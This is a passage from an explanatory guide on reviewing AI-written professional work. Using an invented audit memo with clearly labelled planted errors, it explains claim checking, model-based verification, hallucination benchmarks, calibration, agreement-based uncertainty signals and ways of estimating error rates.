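Answer length also makes the results for model graders hard to interpret. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended answer 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers. But a program that always picked the longer answer would have chosen the intended one 99.3% of the time, so Opus's score isn't evidence that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

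When grading with rubrics, GPT-5.4 had trouble with the penalties. It gave better answers more positive points but also deducted more, which cancelled the gain. Ignoring the penalties raised the share of tasks on which it scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one from 37% to 83%. Longer answers contain more statements that a grader can penalise. The audit rubric should keep its penalties because they catch the most dangerous advice, but an expert should check each one that a model applies.

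### When to use each method

Comparative judgement suits a choice between alternatives, such as two versions of the audit prompt. The firm can run both on the same tasks with the same word limit, hide which prompt produced which memo, and ask several auditors to choose the better one. This is quick with few alternatives, but the number of possible pairs grows fast. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would take about 86 minutes to compare at 1.9 minutes each, while scoring all ten with a rubric would take 47 minutes. The firm can save time by comparing only some of the pairs.

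As in GDPval, the winner of a comparison may still be wrong, for example if both memos overlook the owner's personal account. A rubric is better when the firm needs to know whether a system finds particular issues, avoids particular errors or has become worse after an update. It also records why an answer passed, which a partner or regulator can examine.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods but did not test this. In the audit case, the firm could first use the rubric to reject any memo that accepts the €20,000 or fails to ask for evidence from a lender. Its auditors could then compare the remaining memos in pairs and write down why they preferred each winner. If the same reason keeps coming up and no criterion covers it, the firm could add one that does.

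## Checking an answer for false and distorted claims

A rubric works on a test task because someone has already studied the file and listed what a good answer contains. In live work, an auditor has no such list for a new memo. The auditor has to compare the memo with the ledger, the accounting standard and their own view of what matters, because reading it carefully won't show whether it is right.

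### A procedure for the reviewer

1. Before reading the answer, write down the issues you expect it to cover.
2. Split the answer into single claims, each of which is either right or wrong.
3. Mark the claims that the conclusion depends on.
4. Open the source of each claim, starting with the marked ones. Ask whether the source exists, whether it says this, and whether it still applies.
5. Redo the arithmetic.
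6. Compare the answer with your list and look for omissions.
7. Ask whether the conclusion follows from the corrected claims, and whether the evidence justifies its confidence.

A reviewer has to write the list before reading the answer, because afterwards they will tend to think of the issues it discusses. Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because one sentence can contain a true claim and a false one, and the true one makes the whole sentence look familiar. Marking helps a reviewer with little time decide where to spend it. No published test seems to have measured how many errors the whole procedure catches.

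### The procedure applied to an invented memo

In the invented audit case, the auditor is still deciding whether €20,000 is a large enough allowance for the €400,000 debt. The audit team is assuming for now that the refinancing has a 30% chance of failing. If the refinancing fails, the customer could pay €100,000 on top of the €50,000 it paid in August.

Before opening the AI system's memo, the auditor writes down six issues: how late the debt was, what IFRS 9 requires, the August payment, the evidence for the refinancing, the loss if it fails, and whether any shortfall is material. The memo reads:

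> The customer owed €400,000 on 30 June 2026 and was 95 days late. Under paragraph B5.5.37 of IFRS 9, a debt more than 90 days late is always in default. Paragraph B5.5.92 requires the company to weigh the possible outcomes by their probability. The finance director says the customer is refinancing, but you have no documents to confirm this. If the refinancing fails, the customer can pay only €100,000, so the company will lose €300,000. At your assumed 30% chance of failure, the expected loss is €60,000. The allowance of €20,000 is therefore €40,000 too low. The shortfall is below materiality of €50,000, so the partner can safely accept it.

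It contains four planted faults, shown in bold:

| Claim | Does the conclusion depend on it? | What the auditor finds | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer owed €400,000 | Yes | The ledger agrees | 4 |
| It was 95 days late | No | The ledger agrees | 4 |
| A debt more than 90 days late is always in default | No | **The paragraph allows exceptions** | 4 |
| The company must weigh outcomes by probability | Yes | The rule is real, but **the paragraph number is invented** | 4 |
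| No documents confirm the refinancing | No, although it should | The auditor's notes agree | 4 |
| 30% of €300,000 is €60,000 | Yes | **It is €90,000** | 5 |
| (Nothing about the €50,000 paid in August) | Yes | **The memo leaves it out** | 6 |

The invented paragraph number is the easiest error to catch, because searching the standard for "B5.5.92" finds nothing. According to IFRS Community, the rule is in paragraph 5.5.17. Correcting the number does not change the conclusion, but a partner who quotes the wrong number to the company will look careless.

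Paragraph B5.5.37 exists and mentions 90 days, so a reviewer who checks only for that will pass the memo's citation. The auditor has to read as far as the word "unless", which introduces an exception for good evidence of a later date, as Open Risk Manual's *Rebuttable Presumption* shows. IFRS Community adds that a company should normally define default the same way for all its financial instruments, so an excuse for one customer isn't enough to justify a later date. Records showing that customers in this trade usually pay in full after 120 days might be enough, but a partner who believed the memo's "always" could reject them without reading them.

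The auditor also checks that the memo used the right edition of IFRS 9, since the IFRS Foundation's text refers to earlier versions from 2009, 2010 and 2013.

The auditor should check the memo's method as well as its multiplication. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the IFRS standards, gives an example in its *Transition Resource Group for Impairment of Financial Instruments Meeting Summary* (2015). A loan has a 10% chance of default, and the lender would then recover 30% of what it is owed. The loss in a default is therefore 70%, and the expected loss is 10% of that, or 7% of the loan. The memo uses the same method, so only its multiplication is wrong. The correct result from its figures is €90,000.

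That allowance is still wrong because the memo omits the August payment. No sentence in the memo mentions it, so the auditor can find the omission only by going back to the list. With the €50,000 included, failure would cost €250,000 and the expected loss is €75,000. The memo's allowance is €55,000 too low, which is more than the materiality threshold, so its conclusion is wrong.

The two errors also partly offset each other. Leaving out the payment raised the expected loss by €15,000, and the multiplication error then lowered it by €30,000. The result, €60,000, was close enough to the correct €75,000 to look plausible to someone with a rough figure in mind.

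Even the corrected figure does not justify much confidence, because the shortfall is material only if the chance of failure is above 28%, and the team's 30% is an assumption. At 27% the shortfall would be €47,500 and the partner could accept the allowance. The memo includes the fact that nobody has seen documents for the refinancing, but its advice to accept "safely" does not take this into account. The auditor should get the documents before anyone relies on either answer.

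### When the source does not support the answer

The memo's invented paragraph was attached to a true statement. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) distinguish this failure from a wrong answer. They call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support it, even if the answer is correct. One of their examples correctly states that the US constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded.

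Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools that search a database of legal documents and then write an answer from what they find. Some companies selling such tools had claimed this method avoided hallucinations. The researchers wrote 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test, and ran them between March and May 2024. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. On a sample of 48, another grader who had not seen the first grades agreed with them 85.4% of the time.

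| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Just over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Just over 1 in 6 |

An incomplete answer is a refusal or an answer without sources. Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers than Lexis+ AI, so their similar figures in the last column do not mean they are equally safe. About one in five complete answers from Lexis+ AI was a hallucination, compared with nearly half from each of the other two. GPT-4, which answered without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three.

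The individual errors show why a reviewer has to ask all three questions about a source:

| Question | An error that it would catch |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist |
| Does it say this? | Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner |
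| Does it still apply? | Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited the case in which the court struck the ban down |

Magesh and colleagues consider errors like the last two potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to spot. To catch them, a lawyer has to read enough of the judgment to learn who was speaking and what the court decided.

Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, often when it had found relevant documents and misread them. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a poor search, which contributed to 47% of hallucinations. A lawyer would do best to check for reasoning errors by reading the cited passage closely, and for poor searches by searching again for a better source.

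Claims without a citation also need checking. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case and gave no source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hid citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the statements in place, which would have made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

These figures describe products from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates do not show how often lawyers came across hallucinations in everyday work. There seem to be no comparable independent tests of the 2025 or 2026 versions. The kinds of error are a better guide to what a reviewer should look for now than the percentages are.

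Magesh and colleagues conclude that lawyers must either check every claim by hand, which uses up the time the AI saved, or accept unknown risks. Marking the claims that matter most reduces the work but does not remove it. Many developers are therefore trying to automate the checking.

### How automatic claim checkers work

An automatic claim checker takes over steps 2 and 4 of the procedure. It splits an answer into single claims, searches for a passage relevant to each, and labels each claim by whether the passage supports it. Language models usually do the splitting and labelling.

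Splitting an answer into claims has worked well in tests so far. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims taken from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original answer, though 13 made no sense out of context, for instance because "he" no longer referred to anyone. Professional text may be a little harder to split. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found problems with the splitting in 11 of 120 passages, including five where it slightly changed the meaning.

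*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a model splitting an answer into claims may replace a wrong date with the right one, so that the false statement passes the check. In the audit memo, a splitter that turned "always in default" into "presumed to be in default" would likewise hide the distortion from every later step.

An answer's score also depends on how the checker splits it into claims. Suppose a checker finds support for five of a memo's seven claims, or 71%. If it had split one of those five into three supported claims, the score would have been seven out of nine, or 78%, although the memo would be no more accurate. A reviewer should therefore look at which claims failed and pay little attention to the percentage.

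Some checkers also decide which claims are worth checking. *MedFact* (2025), a set of medical claims in Chinese, selects them by popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness. Those criteria may suit health claims that spread online, but a checker using them would probably skip the August payment, because nobody outside the audit is interested in it. A professional needs to select the claims that the conclusion depends on.

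Next, the checker needs the right source. Claims in long reports often have no citation of their own because they rely on an earlier sentence. *DEER* (2025), a test of expert-style reports, traces such a claim back to the earlier sentence and uses the source cited there.

The labels need exact definitions. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tells a model to label each claim in a clinical text as supported, contradicted or not addressed by a doctor's summary. It treats certainty as part of the claim, so if the summary lists pneumonia as possible and the text states it as fact, the claim is contradicted. Under the same rule, the memo's "always in default" would count as contradicted, because the standard states only a presumption. A claim that the summary does not mention counts as not addressed, even if it is plausible. Human reviewers could use these three labels too.

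*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a claim with several parts as supported only if every part is supported. Under this rule, the checker's mistakes add up. If a checker correctly passes 95% of true parts and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only 81% of true claims with four parts. The reviewer then spends time on true claims that the checker rejected.

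### How accurate the checkers are

*CLAIMGATE* (2026) gives one of the few measurements on professional claims. It checks spoken claims about law or medicine against a fixed collection of authoritative rules. The software finds the rules closest in meaning to the claim, and a language model chooses one and compares it with the claim. The model can choose only from these rules, so it cannot cite an invented one. If none fits, the system returns "not covered".

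On 141 claims that its developers had set aside for testing, the system made 5 serious errors (3.5%), while the same model without the rules made 20 (about 14%). This is good evidence that a checker should work from documents and not from memory. With so few claims, though, the system's true rate of serious errors could easily be anywhere from 1% to 8%. A checker can also reduce its errors by answering "not covered" more often, so a firm comparing two products should ask how many claims each one left undecided.

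Exact quotations make part of the checking more reliable. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests 14 models on 222 invented clinical questions that four medical guidelines can answer, and requires the models to support their answers with word-for-word quotations. An ordinary program checks whether each quotation appears in the guideline, and a language model then judges whether the quotation supports the claim.

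The second check is much harder to automate. Suppose the audit memo had quoted the 90-day presumption exactly but stopped just before "unless". Every quoted word would be in the standard, so the program would pass it, and a model given only the quotation would probably pass it too. The checker should therefore see the whole paragraph from the standard.

### What the checkers miss

A claim checker checks only the sentences in the answer, so it cannot find a fact that the answer leaves out. If the auditor corrected the memo's paragraph number, its "always" and its multiplication, a checker could find every sentence supported while the August payment was still missing. A firm could instead give the system a list of facts and have it check whether the answer mentions each one. But a client's file may contain thousands of facts, and choosing the ones that matter takes judgement, which the reviewer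 applies when making their own list in step 1.

A checker also cannot find an error in the source by comparing the answer with it. If a clerk typed the wrong due date into the sales ledger, the claim that the debt was 95 days late would still match the ledger. The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* forbid the model to use outside knowledge. This stops the model from approving a claim merely because it sounds plausible, but it also lets a mistake in the doctor's summary pass.

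In law, an accurate source may still mislead. Magesh and colleagues decided against automatic grading partly because the reason for an error was often outside the cited document, such as a later case that overruled it or a change in the law. They also found that models could not reliably tell a court's ruling from its passing remarks, and so might treat a remark as authority. A checker that searches for later cases could catch some of these errors, but someone still has to decide which authority prevails.

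### Checking one model with another

Many firms will be tempted to ask a second model to check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let s be the share of the first model's errors that the second shares and therefore approves, and c the share of the remaining errors that it catches. The second model then catches this share of all the errors:

(1 − s) × c

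Suppose the first model writes 1,000 claims, of which 40 are false, and c, the share of unshared errors that the second model catches, is 80%. If the models share no errors, the second catches 32 and leaves 8. If they share half of the errors, the second approves those 20 and catches 16 of the others, which leaves 24. A third model that shares the same 20 errors would catch only about three more, and those 20 would remain however many such models the firm added.

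The second model will also flag some true claims. If it flags 5% of the 960 true claims, it will produce 48 false alarms alongside the 16 real errors it catches. Only one warning in four will then be correct, and a reviewer may start to ignore the warnings.

There seem to be no published measurements of how much models' errors overlap in professional work. Some overlap is likely, because models learn from much of the same text. If many web pages state the 90-day presumption as a flat rule, two models from different companies may both have learned it that way. Agreement between them is then weak evidence that the memo is right, while disagreement is more useful because it shows the auditor which claims to check.

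A firm can reduce the overlap by giving the second model a different task. If the auditor asks "Is this memo correct?", the second model also receives the first one's reasoning and may follow it. It is safer to give the second model one claim and the full text of the cited paragraph, and ask what the paragraph says about the claim. To look for omissions, the auditor can give it the file without the memo, ask which issues matter, and compare its list with their own. The auditor should redo the sums in a spreadsheet and use a text search to confirm that the cited paragraphs exist, because neither check depends on what a language model has learned.

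The firm can also measure what the second model adds by testing it on errors that the firm's own experts have found in the first model's work. If the second model catches 10 out of 50, it catches about 20% of the errors those experts can find. Planting errors in old memos is quick, but it is a weaker test because people tend to plant errors they can imagine, and the first model's real mistakes may be subtler.

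## Estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong

An auditor who has checked part of a memo still has to decide how far to trust the rest, which means estimating how likely the unchecked part is to contain an error. The estimate starts from a base rate, which is how often errors occur in answers of this kind. The auditor then adjusts the estimate up or down using signals such as the model's stated confidence.

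### What a published hallucination rate measures

A firm without its own records may take its base rate from a published hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests models on 3,000 difficult questions about law, health, business and other fields. It sorts the responses into right (c), partly right (p), wrong (i) and declined (a). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its three main figures:

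- Accuracy: c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate: i / (p + i + a)
- Net score: 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it leaves right answers out of the calculation. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, but only 20 of the 80 answers it gave, or 25%, are wrong.

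This rate can rise as a model improves. If the same model learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, its hallucination rate goes up to 67% (20/30), while the share of its answers that are wrong falls to 22% (20/90).

In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

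The net score is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46, got 68 − 46 = 22% wrong. Carbon's net score is 54, so if it got i% wrong, it got (54 + i)% right, and the remaining (46 − i)% are the questions it did not answer correctly. Its hallucination rate of 11% is the share of those questions that it got wrong. This gives i = 0.11 × (46 − i), so Carbon got about 4.6% of all the questions wrong.

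| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | About 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | About 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | About 37% |
| Hallucination rate | About 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 22–24% | 5–7% |

(The last row is a range because the published figures do not separate declined questions from partly right answers.)

Argon's 4% also has a drawback, because Argon must have declined, or only partly answered, about half of the questions or more. It is not among the top three for net score, so its net score is at most 46 and it can have got at most about 48% of the questions right.

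The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Jackson and colleagues consider this harsh, partly because a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36 in their original test. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, but an auditor may well want a larger penalty. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 and Carbon scores about 45.

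These rates also go out of date quickly. The best net score was 4.8 on the original test in November 2025, and it has since risen to 54 on a newer version. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the two versions directly, but easier questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the newer version dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

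### From short questions to a memo

None of these figures is a good base rate for the invented audit memo. In AA-Omniscience, models answer without documents or tools, and each question has one short answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The test also excludes easy questions, so its error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions.

An AI system writing an audit memo can consult the sales ledger and the text of IFRS 9, which should prevent many errors of memory. But it can also misread a paragraph, multiply wrongly or leave out a payment, and these errors are unlikely when it answers a short question. An error rate published for short questions could therefore be too high or too low for memos, and nobody has a formula for converting one rate into the other.

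Tests that supply documents come closer. In GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis also runs, models complete 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of PDFs. A model judges the answers against 1,275 criteria without seeing the PDFs, so this test, like others graded by rubric, can miss false statements.

The best base rate comes from the firm's own record of the same system doing the same kind of work. Suppose the firm has had every claim checked in ten earlier memos on doubtful debts, about 400 claims in all, and estimates that 20 were wrong. That gives a base rate of 5%, although the true rate could easily be from 3% to 8%. The uncertainty is greater if most of the errors came from one or two memos.

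An average error rate can also hide differences between kinds of claim. Amounts copied from a ledger may almost always be right, while descriptions of accounting rules are wrong much more often. A firm with enough records should use a separate base rate for each kind. It should also start a new record when it changes the model or rewrites the prompt, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

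### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to get is the model's own confidence, which the auditor can ask for in the prompt. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so that about 90% of the claims it gives 90% confidence are true.

A preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems, where they were right 58.6% of the time, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. A firm therefore can't correct for the gap by subtracting nine points from a model's stated confidence.

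To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. For a one-year margin, the models put the chance at 34.2% on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. Across all margins, models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models.

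Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It graded them by Brier score, on which lower is better. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

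ffrench-Constant and colleagues also point out that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, which was Claude Opus 4.6. But both scored 0.103 to three decimal places, so this is weak evidence that the two qualities diverge. The five models that did worse than honest guessing, some of them with reasonable accuracy, are better evidence.

A more recent study shows that a model's stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

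The model ranked the problems much better than it estimated its chance of solving each one. It solved four (24%) of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five (7%) of the other 70. Its AUROC was about 0.71, which means that a randomly chosen solved problem would have a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 means the two groups are perfectly separated.

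That figure is imprecise because it is based on only nine successes, some of them closely related. The model also chose the problems, and picking those with the highest estimates tends to select the ones it overrates. Predicting whether it will solve a problem also differs from judging an answer it has already written. Even so, the result supports using stated confidence to decide which claims to check first, without treating a stated 90% as a probability.

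A firm can use its own records to convert a model's stated confidence into a probability of error. It groups past claims by stated confidence and calculates the share that were wrong in each group. If 8% of the claims with a stated confidence of 95% were wrong, then 8% is a better estimate than 5% of the chance that the next such claim is wrong.

### Agreement between repeated answers

An auditor can also run the same prompt several times and see whether the answers agree. Disagreement is much easier to interpret than agreement, because it shows that at least one answer is wrong if the question has only one right answer.

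Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each test. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when the students asked it to reason step by step, but was still wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

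These rates come from older models answering very hard questions, so they don't apply to a current model reading a ledger. The reasons for false agreement could still apply. A model may repeat the same misconception every time, or favour an option because of its position in the list. Ding found that position explained part of the agreement. The audit prompt lists three options, so the auditor could put them in a different order for each run.

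In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT models and at least the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Still, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that using disagreement between models alongside one model's repeated answers identified wrong answers better in most cases than using the repeated answers alone, although the models tested were small.

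These signals may also be weaker in professional fields. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives these AUROC figures for gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that anyone can download:

| Signal | Psychology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Both, with eight answers | 0.81 | 0.68 |

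In law, a model's stated confidence in a single answer was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the answer was wrong. Running the prompt eight times helped, but combining the repeated runs with stated confidence added almost nothing. A firm that reads that a signal worked in another field should therefore test it on its own work.

### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is easy when the answers are A, B, C or D. Two memos can make the same point in different words, so a program that compared their wording would find disagreement where there is none. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is:

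−Σ p × ln(p)

The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the auditor asks ten times whether a company can ever treat a debt more than 90 days late as not in default. If seven answers mean "yes, with good evidence" and three mean "no", the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61. An even split would give 0.69, and ten answers with the same meaning would give 0.

The measure detects only some hallucinations. Several papers, including *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), call these confabulations. If a model makes the same mistake every time, all its answers fall into one group and the entropy is 0, as it would be if they were all correct.

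When models get a question wrong, their answers often all have the same meaning. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the measure at the financial company BNY on seven sets of questions. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all the answers had the same meaning ranged from 39% for ambiguous general questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts with easily confused names.

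Pawar and colleagues also tried measures that use more information. One scores how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. Another uses the probabilities that the model assigned to each token as it wrote, which some companies make available to customers. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC figures on two sets of financial questions were:

| Signal | Finance and law knowledge | Financial summaries |
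|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Degree of similarity between answers | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy was useless on both sets. Each of the other signals worked fairly well on one set and poorly on the other, so a firm that tested only one kind of task could easily have chosen the wrong signal for the other kind. The sets contained 200 and 171 questions, which is too few to reliably rank signals that performed similarly.

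For a long memo, the auditor needs a score for each claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a way to get one. A program collects 25 other answers to the same prompt, labels each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it, and calculates the entropy of the labels. A true claim will also get a high score if only half of the answers mention it, because the program counts "not addressing it" as a separate label.

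Repeated answers can also reveal omissions. If six of ten memos mention the August payment and the auditor's memo does not, the auditor knows to look into it.

### A failed source lookup

Unlike the signals so far, a failed lookup comes from outside the model. It occurs when the auditor or a program searches for a cited source and can't find it. This is almost conclusive evidence against the citation, but weaker evidence against the claim attached to it. In the invented memo, the rule was real even though its paragraph number was invented. A lookup can also fail because the auditor has the wrong edition or the model has mistyped a number.

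Finding a cited source should reassure the auditor much less than failing to find it should worry them, because an answer can misrepresent a real source, as the memo did with the 90-day presumption.

### Combining the base rate with a signal

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with a signal. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong, and a signal flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. The chance that a flagged claim is wrong is:

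(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 27%

The chance that an unflagged claim is wrong is:

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.7%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 400 typical claims:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 38 | 52 | 27% |
| Not flagged | 6 | 342 | 348 | 1.7% |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |

The flag catches 70% of the errors, but far fewer than 70% of the claims it flags are wrong, contrary to what many people expect. Right claims outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. The flag is still valuable because the auditor can find 14 of the 20 errors by checking 52 claims.

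The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Chance of error if flagged | Chance of error if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 64% | 7.7% |

The calculation assumes that the signal works as well on this claim as on the claims used to measure it. That assumption fails for errors the model makes consistently. If the model has learned the 90-day presumption as a rule without exceptions, it will state the rule with high confidence in every run, so the signal won't flag the claim and the 1.7% estimate will be far too low.

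A second signal helps if its mistakes are separate from the first's. If a second signal with the same rates also flags the claim, the chance of an error rises from 27% to 72%, provided the two signals are independent for both right and wrong claims. The chance stays at 27% if the second signal always repeats the first. Stated confidence and agreement between runs probably overlap because they come from the same model. A failed lookup is more likely to add new information.

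### From single claims to a whole document

Even when each claim is unlikely to be wrong, a document with many claims can be more likely than not to contain an error. Suppose the AI system writes a longer version of the invented memo, with 40 claims, and the signal flags none of them. Each claim has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 claims are right is 0.98^40, or 45%, so the chance of at least one error is 55%. To be 95% sure that the memo has no errors, the firm would need an error rate of about 0.13% per claim, or one in 780.

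Errors are often linked. If the system misreads a due date, every claim that depends on that date will be wrong. One false statement can also lead to more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* reports in its subtitle that hallucinations "snowball faster" in bigger models.

If the 40 claims form ten independent groups of four, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. The average is still 0.8 errors per memo, because fewer memos contain errors but each of those contains at least four. An auditor who doesn't know how the errors are related can say only that the chance is between 2% and 80%. It is 2% if all 40 claims are always right or wrong together, and 80% if no memo ever contains more than one error.

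The 55% also counts trivial errors. If the memo's conclusion depends on only five of the claims, the chance that at least one of those is wrong is about 10%, again assuming that errors are independent. This figure is more useful to the partner, and the auditor can reduce it quickly by checking five sources. But it is right only if the important claims are no harder than the rest. That may be optimistic, because the conclusion often depends on the claims that take the most interpretation. The figure also doesn't account for anything the memo omits.

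### What a clean sample proves

A firm with hundreds of memos may prefer to check a random sample of claims. Suppose an auditor checks 60 and finds no errors. If 5% of all the claims were wrong, a sample that size would still contain no errors about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60), so the firm can't confidently rule out an error rate of up to about 5%.

If the check finds no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked. To bring it down to 1%, the firm would have to check 300 claims and find no errors. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

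This reasoning has three assumptions, and each can fail in practice:

- The auditor chose the claims at random. An auditor in a hurry may pick claims that are easy to check, which are also more likely to be right.
- The auditor would have noticed any error in the sample. If auditors notice only 60% of errors, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%.
- The claims were independent. Sixty claims from two memos provide less information than 60 claims from 60 memos, because one misread document can affect many claims in the same memo.

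The limit also applies only to the claims the firm sampled from. Finding no errors in a sample of memos about ordinary late payers is little evidence that a memo about a customer that is refinancing will be correct.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose two auditors separately check the 400 claims in the firm's ten earlier memos. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10. Six errors appear on both lists, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors.

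The second auditor found six of the first auditor's 12 errors, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. If her 10 errors are half of the total, there are about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

About four errors therefore remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Including the unseen errors raises the firm's base rate from 4% (16/400), which counts only the errors that the auditors found, to 5%.

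The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 40 errors, five of them so obvious that both auditors find them. Of the 35 subtle ones, the first auditor finds seven and the second finds five, with one in common. Their lists again contain 12 and 10 errors with six shared, so the formula still gives 20, but 24 errors remain unseen instead of four. When some errors are much harder to find than others, the estimate is usually too low.

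The auditors must also work independently. If they discuss the memos first, they will find more errors in common and the estimate will be too low. If one concentrates on the accounting rules and the other on the arithmetic, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be too high. Correct claims that an auditor marks as errors also tend to raise the estimate, because the other auditor is unlikely to make the same mistake.

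With such small numbers, one shared error more or less changes the estimate considerably. Five shared errors would imply 24 in total, and seven would imply about 17. If neither auditor could have found an error, for example because the evidence was never in the file, comparing their lists will not reveal it. The estimate is most useful as a warning that many more errors probably remain when two careful reviewers find few of the same ones.

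### Reporting the estimate

A partner who reads only "10% chance of error" can't tell whether the figure came from 400 checked claims or from the model's own opinion, or whether the error would be a wrong paragraph number or a wrong conclusion. A short form can supply that information. For the longer version of the invented memo, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | At least one error in the five claims that the conclusion depends on |
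| Estimate | About 10%, and plausibly 5–15% |
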